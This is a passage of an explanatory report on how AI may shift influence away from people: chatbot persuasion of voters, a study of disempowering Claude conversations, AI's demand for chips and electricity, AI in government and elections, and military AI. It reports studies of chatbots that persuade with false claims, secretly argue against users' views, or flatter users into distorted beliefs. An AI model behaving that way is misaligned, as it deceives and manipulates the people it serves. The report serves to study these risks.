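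According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had over 2,300 Americans talk for about six minutes in late summer 2024 with a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris for president. Harris voters who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot moved almost four points towards him on a 100-point scale. Chatbots that supported a person's existing choice had little effect, and right-leaning chatbots made more false claims than left-leaning ones. That four-point shift is much smaller than the effect in the British experiments, perhaps because people had firmer views about Trump and Harris than about most policies, though the two projects also used different models and methods.

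### From paid volunteers to a campaign

Participants in these experiments had agreed to talk, and Nature Asia notes that those in the study by Lin and colleagues knew the AI would try to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues regard attention as perhaps the most important limit, because it is unclear how many people would choose to sit through a demanding political discussion with a chatbot. If a conversation moves people by 10 points, 40% of the effect lasts until polling day, and one voter in 50 has such a conversation, the electorate's average opinion moves by 0.08 points. A campaign could gain more from the same number of conversations by targeting undecided voters in close contests, but so could its opponents.

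*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates from simulations that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. A $1 million budget would persuade roughly 14,000 to 21,000 people instead of 10,000. This would give a campaign a useful advantage but hardly a new kind of power, at least while both sides can buy chatbots.

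An assistant that people already use has a ready audience. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people, some of whom used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. This had little effect, most likely because the subject seldom came up. An assistant that kept bringing up politics would have more chances to persuade but would also be easier to catch. The experiment is the best evidence so far about everyday use, but it covered only eight weeks and one policy, so it can't rule out a slow effect from years of slanted answers on many subjects.

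People who do engage with AI may change their behaviour as well as their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on political behaviour after conversations with AI. This makes it less likely that participants in such experiments merely give the answers they think researchers want. But the researchers arranged the conversations, so it remains unclear whether people would pay attention to a persuasive AI outside an experiment.

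### Handing over judgement

People can give up their own judgement even when nobody sets out to persuade them. *Who's in Charge?* looks for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. It defines people as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

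The paper's example is a resident deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince the resident that the forest is scrubland when it contains endangered species. It might press them into ranking jobs above nature when they don't believe that. Or it might draft a comment to the council that misstates their position, which they send because they are short of time. Under the paper's definition, asking for advice isn't disempowering by itself, and neither is losing a skill such as navigating by the stars.

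Researchers can't read people's values from a chat, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. A severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases involving value judgements or actions were rarer, but each type still occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. If a service handled 100 million conversations a day, 76,000 of them would have a severe potential to distort beliefs.

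Moderate or severe potential was much more common in conversations on personal subjects, appearing in about 8% of those about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about society and culture, but in fewer than 1% of those about software. Distorted beliefs came more from flattery than from invented facts, as when the assistant confirmed a user's suspicion that people were following them. Other users asked for the exact words to send to a partner and apparently sent them unchanged.

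Harm was visible in some conversations. In 0.048% people had apparently adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they had taken an action that didn't fit their values. Some regretted messages the AI had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because most people who regret following advice don't go back and tell the chatbot. But the study doesn't show what they would have done without AI, when they could also have got bad advice from friends or horoscopes.

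An AI model did the rating, and over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard because the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe). A program that always answered "mild" would meet it for every conversation except those the human rated severe. The data also come from one company's assistant, and the researchers examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow anyone over time.

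In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of person who chooses to leave a rating may also have changed. More worryingly, conversations with this potential got more approval than average, so developers who train assistants to please users could encourage it by accident. Anthropic's own training signal seems to have been neutral, since using it to pick among replies to 360 invented prompts did not change the share of disempowering replies by much.

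### Can advice improve judgement?

*Who's in Charge?* looks only for harm, so it can't show how often the same assistant corrected a false belief or helped somebody work out what they wanted. The clearest evidence of a benefit comes from the forecasting experiment described earlier, in which an AI assistant made people's predictions more accurate. Forecasts have right answers, but it's harder to tell whether advice has improved somebody's vote, because that depends on what the voter cares about.

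The persuasion experiments provide indirect evidence about whether chatbots improve people's judgement. If people change their minds because they have learned something true, their judgement may have improved, and most of the claims in those conversations were accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that one kind of extra training made models' claims about 5 percentage points more accurate without making the models less persuasive. But a chatbot instructed to win an argument presents only one side, which can badly mislead people even when every statement is true.

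An adviser that doesn't take sides would be more useful. *A conversational AI toolkit for citizen deliberation in party primary elections* (Villaplana and Malý, 2026) describes a free tool that organises public information about candidates and leaves the choice to the voter. It covers integrity, leadership style and other qualities that ordinary voting guides tend to leave out. The paper presents a design but no evidence that people who use the tool choose better. A test could ask voters in advance which policies and qualities mattered most to them, then check whether those who used the tool were more likely than those who didn't to pick the candidate who matched.

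## Observation of markets: household spending and AI's demand for resources

If people were losing influence as consumers, household spending should be shrinking as a share of output, but in the United States it isn't yet. YCharts' *US Personal Consumption Expenditures* puts the share at 68.2% of GDP in September 2025, almost the same as a year earlier and above the long-term average of 64.4%. *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, by the bank economist Knightley, gives figures for the second quarter of 2026 that imply a share between 66% and 69%.

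Household spending's share of GDP is a poor guide to how well people live. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Shares of gross domestic product*, it was 81.8% in 1932, when households were poor but companies had almost stopped investing. It was below 54% in 1942, when factories were making weapons, and it recovered after the war. So a fall over a few years needn't be permanent. A steady share can also hide a change in who does the spending.

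### Spending without wages

Labour income has fallen as a share of output in the United States. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* reports an official estimate of 52.8% for the second quarter of 2026, down from 63.9% in early 2000 and the lowest since the series began in 1947. Kulveit and colleagues' claim that labour's share has barely changed in a century is therefore hard to defend for the United States. Pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. According to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 that employees get less than half.

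AI can't have started the decline in labor's share of US national income. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that Barr, a Federal Reserve official, says the decline began in 2001, two decades before ChatGPT.

Households have kept spending partly because many of them own shares. In *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, Baker (2026) calculates that total real pay and benefits rose only 0.9% over the past year, while consumption grew at an annual rate of 3.8% in the third quarter. Some people are using up savings, but Baker thinks the more important reason is that richer households are spending gains from the stock market.

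Knightley estimates that this effect adds $144 billion a year to spending, or 0.44% of GDP. Households' financial assets have grown by $33 trillion since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If people spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar, that makes about $500 billion, which Knightley spreads over three and a half years. The estimate may be too low, because economists' figures for the share of a gain that people spend are usually per year. The extra spending would then be about $500 billion a year, or 1.5% of GDP. But AI did not cause the whole rise in share prices, so the extra spending due to AI must be less than either figure.

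Household spending now depends more on the stock market. Econbrowser's *"Core GDP" and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* estimated in August that if real household wealth stayed flat in 2026, consumption growth would be about one percentage point lower.

American consumers as a group have therefore kept their share of the economy, but more of that share now comes from people who own capital. The fifth of households with the highest incomes hold 72% of the country's wealth, and the bottom 60% hold 15%. This resembles the future that Trammell and Patel describe, though most households still live mainly on wages.

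### How much of growth is AI?

Estimates of AI's contribution to US economic growth in 2025 range from nearly none of it to nearly all of it. Gizmodo's *AI Added Basically Zero to US Economic Growth Last Year* attributes the view in its title to Goldman Sachs. It also reports a calculation by the Harvard economist Jason Furman that investment in information processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of the year. Furman put such investment at only about 4% of GDP. A small part of the economy can account for most of its growth if the rest barely grows. For example, if output rises from 100 to 101 and a part worth 4 grows to 4.92, that part has supplied 92% of the growth.

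Furman's category includes a lot besides AI, such as ordinary office computers. Imports are the larger problem. Suppose an American company spends $100 on servers and $80 of that goes to foreign factories. Statisticians add $100 to investment and subtract $80 for imports, so GDP rises by $20. They subtract imports because GDP is meant to count only American output, not because imports make the country poorer.

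This adjustment for imports is large for AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) found that American purchases of computers and related equipment grew at annual rates of 104%, 62% and 46% in the first three quarters of 2025, but factories abroad make most of the chips and assemble many of the servers. AI-related products made up 23% of American imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026).

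*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) estimates AI's contribution to growth before and after subtracting imports. The table compares these estimates with the contribution of household spending, taken from BEA's *Contributions to percent change in real gross domestic product*. All figures are percentage points of annualised growth.

| Quarter | Household spending | AI investment before imports | AI investment after imports |
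|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1.30 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.95 | 1.18 | 0.73 |

The last column shows how much AI investment added to American production. In early 2026, AI investment accounted for about a third of the 2.1% total growth. The column before imports are subtracted better shows who is competing for the world's resources, because a chip made in Taiwan for an American data centre is no longer available to anyone else. By that measure, AI investment contributed more to demand growth than household spending did in the first quarter of 2026, though household spending is still far larger in total.

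Later estimates support the same conclusion. Knightley attributes 50% of growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026 to technology investment, using the broadest definition and without subtracting imports. With a narrower definition and imports subtracted, the share is 36%. Growth then rose to 4.3% in the third quarter, with increases in both investment and consumer spending, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Wiseman (2026), covering the first estimate in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, reported that investment in information processing equipment was growing at 37.4%. Brown (2026) notes in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* that household spending stalled after inflation in October, but one month is too short to show a trend.

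### Counting the same dollar twice

AI's share of total output is harder to measure than its share of growth, because AI companies buy so much from one another. Suppose a customer pays an AI company $100, and the company pays $60 of that to a data centre owner. Adding the two companies' revenues gives $160, although the customer spent only $100. If the customer is an insurer that uses the AI to handle claims, the $100 doesn't appear separately in GDP, because the price of the insurance already includes it.

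Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, avoid some of this by estimating what it would cost to rent all the computing power that AI uses in the United States. They get $37 billion for 2023, $90 billion for 2024 and $219 billion for 2025. The last figure is about 0.7% of GDP. It measures the use of chips that year, not investment in new ones. If this rental cost kept growing at 142% a year, as in 2025, and GDP grew by 6% a year before adjusting for inflation, it would reach about 8% of GDP in 2028. Growth this fast rarely lasts, but the calculation shows why a small share today isn't very reassuring.

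Korinek and McKelvey also propose separate accounts for an "AI GDP", which treat AI as an economy that trades with the human one. Electricity and computing equipment would count as its imports. The proposal applies to statistics an idea from Korinek's earlier model, that machines can be treated as agents that absorb resources. They calculate that AI GDP grew by more than 2,500% in both 2024 and 2025, but most of that growth reflects their estimate that the price of a given quality of AI output falls by 94% a year, so that a dollar buys about 16 times as much. A machine that answers 16 times as many questions with the same chips and electricity takes no more resources from people. The growth in spending therefore matters more for competition over resources.

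### Memory chips and cheap phones

Korinek's model predicts that inputs that both people and machines use will become more expensive. Memory chips, which go into phones, laptops and AI data centres, are the clearest case so far. Soto and colleagues describe the fast memory used for AI as an increasingly binding constraint. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix supply most of this memory and about 70% of the world's DRAM, the standard working memory in computers.

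In *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026), Android Authority reports estimates by the market research company IDC. Supply agreements and firm orders for AI now take about half of the available memory capacity. IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026 than in 2025, and shipments of both phones and PCs to fall by about 14% in 2026 and again in 2027. It expects cheap phones to be affected most, with shipments of phones priced under $200 falling by two-thirds, from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027.

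When memory prices rise, buyers of cheap phones lose first. If the memory in a phone costs $30 more, a $120 phone becomes 25% more expensive and a $1,000 phone only 3%. Somebody with $120 to spend may have to keep an old phone or go without. That person loses out, though nobody took anything from them, because a richer buyer was willing to pay more for the same chips.

However, the forecast probably exaggerates the harm in two ways. First, if a shop sells one phone for $100 and another for $700, the average price is $400. If it stops selling the cheaper one, the average rises to $700 even though neither phone's price has changed. Part of the 29% is presumably due to this effect. Second, a phone whose price rises from $190 to $210 leaves the under-$200 category but stays on the market.

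Other goods show some of the same pressure. Prices of computers and related equipment had been falling for decades, but Baker reports that they rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter. Businesses in some areas can't find construction workers, and building other than data centres has been falling since early 2025. Housing construction has fallen in six of the last seven quarters. The link to AI is weaker in construction, because high mortgage rates have hurt housing and the deportation of workers has made the labour shortage worse. Many economists think AI spending has pushed up interest rates, but Baker isn't sure.

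### Electricity

Electricity is a less clear case. PJM, the organisation that runs the grid for all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, DC, holds auctions that pay power stations to be available when demand is highest. In 2025 its independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, calculated that the auction for 2025–26, which cost $14.7 billion, would have cost $9.3 billion less without data centres' existing and expected demand. The difference is roughly $140 for each person in the region, though businesses pay part of it.

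Yet rising demand doesn't always raise prices. In *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* (2025), Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that states where electricity demand grew more between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price rises, or price falls once adjusted for inflation. In Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, the average price fell after adjusting for inflation.

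Much of the cost of electricity is for power lines and other equipment, which customers share. Suppose a grid costs $1 billion a year and delivers 10 billion kilowatt-hours, or 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If data centres raise deliveries to 12.5 billion and the existing grid has enough capacity, the cost falls to 8 cents. If they also require new lines that cost $500 million a year, it rises to 12 cents. The effect on customers therefore depends heavily on whether a region has spare capacity, which growing demand can use up.

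The state comparisons also don't rule out losses for households. They use an average price for all customers, and data centres usually pay less per kilowatt-hour than homes do, so the average can fall as data centres use a larger share of the electricity, even if no household's bill falls. The results also mostly predate the latest surge in building, while the PJM auctions reflect expected demand. Electricity shows that AI can make a shared resource more expensive, but regulators' decisions about who pays for new equipment may matter as much as the demand itself.

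### An ordinary boom?

Many economists would see this as a normal investment cycle. Companies are building equipment for a promising technology, as they did with railways and the internet. Prices of scarce inputs rise, suppliers expand, and prices fall again. Memory prices, for example, rose sharply in 2017 and 2018 and fell sharply in 2019. Korinek's long-run results depend on a resource in fixed supply, whereas memory makers can expand production, although chip factories cost tens of billions of dollars and take years to build.

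On this view, AI's demand for resources also comes from humans, because companies build data centres to sell services to people and other companies, and their shareholders expect to keep the profits. Soto and colleagues judge that the evidence fits a construction phase better than the start of widespread displacement. Productivity has not grown clearly faster in sectors more exposed to AI, and most companies that use AI still use it lightly.

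That reading fits the present evidence better than the idea that machines have begun to outbid people on their own behalf. But household customers don't yet pay for much of the boom; businesses and investors supply most of the money. Rubinton and Patro (2026) report in *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* that 55% of Americans used generative AI in August 2025, but bank data cited by Knightley suggest that only 2% to 3% of households pay for it, typically $20 to $30 a month. Even at the top of both ranges, that comes to less than $1.5 billion a year. The true figure may be higher, since banks can't easily identify subscriptions bought through an app store, but it is surely small beside $219 billion of computing.

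Business customers may be enough to sustain AI's demand for resources. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that, if usage and prices stay at current levels, services from new data centres could soon add about as much to GDP as the investment in them has. If usage or prices fell, companies would build less and chips would become cheaper, as in any bust.

But someone buying a cheap phone gains little from knowing that a human shareholder outbid them for resources. Even an ordinary boom can move resources from people with little money to people with a lot. AI would be different if its demand for resources no longer depended on selling anything to most people.

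### What AI agents buy

An AI assistant can send someone to a shop's website, recommend a product or complete a purchase. Most published figures cover visits and recommendations. Adobe, which tracks visits to American retail websites, reported about nine times as many visits from AI services on Black Friday 2025 as a year earlier. The growth started from a very low base, and people still made the purchases themselves.

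Salesforce, which makes software for online shops, said that AI "influenced" a fifth of online orders worldwide, worth $67 billion, in the week around Black Friday 2025. These include orders in which the shop's own software recommended products or handled customer service. An order counts if the customer bought socks after seeing them recommended, even if they would have bought them anyway, so the figure doesn't measure how much people let AI choose for them.

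Completed purchases were much rarer. In December 2025 Visa, which handles more than 200 billion payments a year, announced that agents had made hundreds of purchases in its trials with partners. The simulated shops and office markets described earlier therefore tested a kind of buying that hardly existed outside them at the time. Agents have become far more capable since then, so the number of purchases must have grown.

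In all these cases the agent spends somebody else's money. No legal system lets an AI own property, and people control the arrangements that look like exceptions. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that had been asking for money on social media, but its human creator controlled the account. AI systems also influence far larger sums when they advise companies on what to buy, including computing power. The companies own what they buy, but spending statistics don't measure how much the AI influenced the decision.

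### Telling a boom from a lasting shift

Memory prices offer the most direct test of Korinek's model. If this is an ordinary boom, new factories should bring prices down within a few years, and phones under $200 should return. If AI companies bought up each addition to supply and cheap phones stayed scarce for a decade, the model would be much more plausible. Soto and colleagues suggest watching for investment that keeps rising while new construction levels off, which could be an early sign that suppliers can't keep up. They also see a growing productivity gap between sectors with high and low exposure to AI as a possible sign of broader change.

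Household spending needs a breakdown by source of income and by wealth, because it could stay at 68% of GDP while wage earners' share of it shrank and shareholders' share grew. The 1942 figure shows that the percentage can fall sharply for a temporary reason, so a decline would mean more if it lasted through both a boom and a bust.

The most useful new statistic would be the share of AI output that serves people. Korinek and McKelvey have to assume that about half of AI computing goes to customers and half to research and training, because companies publish so little data. Research can also serve future customers, so a larger research share wouldn't prove anything by itself. But if AI companies used a growing share of their output to build more AI while sales to everyone else stopped growing, human customers would be losing influence over what the sector produces.

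Payment networks could count the purchases AI agents complete and record whether a person approved each one, set only a budget, or set no limit. They could also record who owns the account and who can close it.

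## Observation of governments and armed forces that use AI

An AI agent can complete a purchase without anyone approving it, but most government decisions still need an official's signature. Knowing whether officials could refuse to sign, and how often they refuse, therefore helps show who actually governs.

### Albania's AI minister

On 11 September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, a computer-generated woman, as minister of state for AI. According to the European Union's security research institute (EUISS, 2025), Diella's job was to oversee public procurement, and Albania was the first country to appoint an AI system to its cabinet.

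Diella's appointment left people in charge. A decree of 19 September made Rama responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of the virtual ministry, and AlgorithmWatch concluded in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* that Diella wasn't really part of the government. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault describes a plan in which the software helps to draft requirements, set price limits and check bidders' documents. Under the plan, a human expert reviews the software's recommendations at each stage and can overrule them before they become official.

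They may not have had much to overrule. In *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, a notice from the government's information agency, MIA, the economy minister still describes AI in procurement as a goal for the autumn of the following year. In September 2026, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* reported that the agency that developed Diella was under investigation for suspected bid-rigging. Even software that scores bids fairly can't do much about corruption among the people who decide what it scores.

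Hasanaliaj (2026) asks in *Albania's AI Turn* who is in charge when algorithms shape decisions. In Albania, it still seems to be Rama and his officials.

### Officials who could say no

AI has had a more direct part in writing laws. In 2023 a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, had ChatGPT draft a bill to exempt residents from paying for stolen water meters. All 36 councillors voted for it. They could have rejected it, but he didn't tell the others that ChatGPT had written it until after the vote. Still, he had chosen the bill's aim, so ChatGPT's role was clerical.

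In April 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced an office that would use AI to draft new laws and suggest changes to existing ones. A system that suggests which laws to change has more influence than one that only writes what politicians ask for, because politicians may never consider the changes it leaves out.

Figures on how often officials overrule software are rare. The clearest come from Poland, where job centres began in 2014 to use a program simpler than today's AI to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100. Researchers who studied the program attributed this to lack of time and fear of supervisors, though it could also mean that the program was very good. Poland's constitutional court ruled against the scheme's legal basis in 2018, and the government abandoned it the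 next year.

The Australian government removed most human checking from Robodebt, a scheme to recover overpaid benefits. The computer spread people's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in half a year and claimed benefits in the other half appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when they had no work. The scheme began in 2016, and in 2020 the government agreed to refund about 470,000 debts.

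This was arithmetic, not AI, but it supports Kulveit and colleagues' point that clerks protect people by declining to apply absurd rules. Citizens also reversed the decision through the courts and political pressure, though it took about four years.

### AI money in the midterms

AI companies and investors have tried to influence who writes the rules. In the 2026 US midterm elections, AI super PACs (political funds that can spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates) spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats, according to Stan's *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

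The money came mainly from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to the non-profit behind Public First.

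Their biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI safety law, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety, so each network could consider the result a defeat.

In South Carolina's Senate race, the Republican Darline Graham lost despite receiving $4.8 million in support, by Stan's count. Her opponent had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures around the country.

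*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) groups the AI and cryptocurrency industries together in its title. The side they backed had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election, and $74.7 million had gone to losing campaigns. But cryptocurrency groups had spent $64 million of that on a single race in Ohio. AI groups had spent only about $7 million, less than a tenth of their total, on candidates who lost competitive general elections.

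Much of the rest went to primaries and safe seats, where a donor can build up goodwill without changing the result. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), White shows how this inflates success rates. Candidates backed by Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency network, won all 74 races in which they were the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

The results suggest that money couldn't reliably overcome voters' dislike of data centres, but they don't show that it had no effect. Nearly all the losers in these races were Republicans, in an election where Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). The losers might have lost by more without the money. Legislators who won may also remember who paid for their advertising, or fear what the same groups could spend against them.

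The companies could also influence the rules without an election. On 29 September, five weeks before polling day, AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump at the White House. Voluntary commitments don't need a vote in Congress, and a company can abandon them more easily than it can break a law.

On 9 September, almost three weeks before the signing, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) had asked Trump to make public a separate, confidential framework for government reviews of advanced AI. Voters can't judge an arrangement they aren't allowed to read, which makes it harder to punish a politician for it than for a bad law.

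### The Pentagon and its supplier

Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the armed forces could use its Claude models. The company's contracts ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered that AI contracts allow any lawful use. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and it refused on 26 February.

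On 3 March Hegseth formally labelled Claude a "significant supply chain risk". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, the Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
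|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal court in San Francisco | For Anthropic: temporarily blocked a government-wide ban on Claude |
| 8 April | Appeals court in Washington, DC | For the government: left the Pentagon's label in place during the case |
| 27 August | Federal court in San Francisco | For Anthropic: one label was unlawful and violated the company's constitutional rights |
| 25 September | Appeals court in Washington, DC | For the government, 2–1: upheld the other label |

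MeriTalk reported that after the first two rulings, Anthropic could work with other agencies but not the Pentagon, and defence contractors could use Claude only outside their Pentagon work.

The judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, pointed out that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a danger, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The majority in Washington found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains that the majority accepted Anthropic's ability to influence its own models as a security concern. Any company that updates its models has that ability, so the reasoning could apply to every AI supplier.

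CCIA, a technology industry association, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the court relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words supported a different reading. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In late November, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably rehear it, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*

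An elected government can fairly object to a company deciding which lawful operations the government may carry out. But if machines replace soldiers who might refuse an order, a supplier's conditions are one of the few remaining ways for somebody outside the government to refuse. These conditions are a weaker safeguard than a reluctant army, because no government can replace its whole army in the 180 days the Pentagon gave itself to replace a supplier.

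### Drones and soldiers in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best evidence of how far machines have replaced soldiers. In March 2025 Roman Kostenko, a senior Ukrainian member of parliament, told *The New York Times* that drones caused about 70% of casualties on both sides. A month earlier Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, had estimated that small drones accounted for 60% to 70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment.

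These figures show that drones have taken over much of artillery's work, which caused most casualties earlier in the war, but the drones still need crews. A pilot flies each of the common attack drones by video, and other crew members prepare the explosives, watch for jamming and repair equipment. Watling and Reynolds also found that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's attack drones failed to reach their targets. If 70% fail, a crew must launch more than three for each one that arrives. Some newer drones can steer themselves over the last few hundred metres, so jamming no longer stops them, but a person has usually already chosen the target.

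Ground robots carry ammunition, collect the wounded, lay mines and sometimes fire machine guns. Ukraine's defence ministry planned to supply 15,000 of them in 2025. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade said it had attacked Russian positions near Kharkiv with dozens of robots and drones and no infantry. In July 2025 another brigade said its machines had forced Russian soldiers to surrender without help from infantry. The only accounts of these attacks come from the brigades, which had reason to advertise their success. Even if the accounts are accurate, a robot can drive soldiers out of a trench more easily than it can hold the trench for months.

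The Ukrainian and Russian armies both still need large numbers of people. Ukraine lowered its minimum age for conscription from 27 to 25 in 2024. In January 2026 its new defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and two million men were wanted for avoiding the draft. Vladimir Putin said in September 2025 that Russia had more than 700,000 soldiers at the front. Drones may even increase the demand for infantry, because they kill so many of the soldiers who hold the line or carry supplies to it.

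The war therefore doesn't support the view that states have stopped needing soldiers, even where they use more robots than any state before them. Fedorov's figures also show that ordinary people can still withhold military service on a scale that worries a government. If robots could hold trenches, far fewer people would be able to put pressure on a government this way.

### Twenty seconds per target

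AI has changed how armed forces choose targets more quickly than it has changed who holds territory. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. According to the officers, it had marked up to 37,000 people early in the war, and the army knew that about 10% of its identifications were wrong. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man.

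At that speed, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. If a tenth were wrong, the list would include 3,700 people who weren't militants, and checking their sex would catch only the women. Israel's army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence and said that analysts examined each target independently. In both accounts a person made the final decision, but they differ on whether that person had enough time to judge each target.

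American exercises suggest a similar pace. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that an army unit using Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting system, could do with about 20 people what had taken around 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The unit's goal was to make 1,000 decisions an hour about whether to attack a target. If all 20 people split the work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That may be far too little time when the target is a house that may contain a family, though it may be plenty for a tank in an open field.

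American policy doesn't rule this out, because it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't require anyone to approve each shot. Even a rule that did would achieve little unless it also set a minimum time for review or specified what evidence the person must examine.

### Which countries would gain?

For most of history, a country with more people could usually raise a larger army. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect AI to weaken this link. They argue that capable AI agents turn capital into labour, so a country's power may come to depend on how good its AI systems are and how many advanced chips it has to run them.

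Suppose a poor country can recruit a million soldiers and spend $10 billion a year, while a rich one can recruit only 100,000 but spend $30 billion. If each soldier costs $10,000 a year, the poor country can afford all million. The rich country spends $1 billion on its soldiers and can't recruit more with the remaining $29 billion. If a robot could do a soldier's work for about $32,000 a year, that money would buy 900,000 robots, and the two forces would be equal. At $60,000 per robot, the rich country's force would be a little over half as large as the poor country's. Robots could therefore reduce or close the gap between the two forces even if each cost several times as much as a soldier.

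South Korea looks like an obvious winner from military AI because it has an excellent electronics industry and is short of soldiers. Its armed forces shrank by about a fifth in six years, to roughly 450,000 in 2025, because it has so few young men. North Korea has over a million soldiers but very little electronics industry, so it would be the clearest loser if it had no nuclear weapons.

Among the great powers, the United States has the advantage if software and advanced chips are scarce, while China has it if factories are, because China produces around 30% of the world's manufactured goods, far more than any other country. Ukraine builds millions of drones a year but has relied heavily on Chinese parts. Most of the best chips come from Taiwan, a nearby island that China claims, so the American lead in AI depends on a supply that a war could cut off.

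Hendrycks and colleagues also consider a more sudden change, in which AI gives one state what they call a strategic monopoly. An AI-designed cyberweapon could destroy a rival's infrastructure without affecting its nuclear weapons. AI might also find every submarine and mobile missile launcher, or make missile defence reliable enough to stop retaliation.

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, an American research institute, list "wonder weapons", which would give a sudden and decisive military advantage, among five national security problems that very capable AI could create. But in the same 2025 paper they point out that new technologies have rarely given such an advantage, nuclear weapons being the main exception. Armed forces usually gain more by adopting a technology widely and reorganising around it than by having it first. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about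 economies.

The Pentagon's CJADC2 programme aims to connect sensors, commanders and weapons and use AI to speed up decisions. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office was still recommending that the Pentagon create a framework to guide its investments and measure progress, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026).

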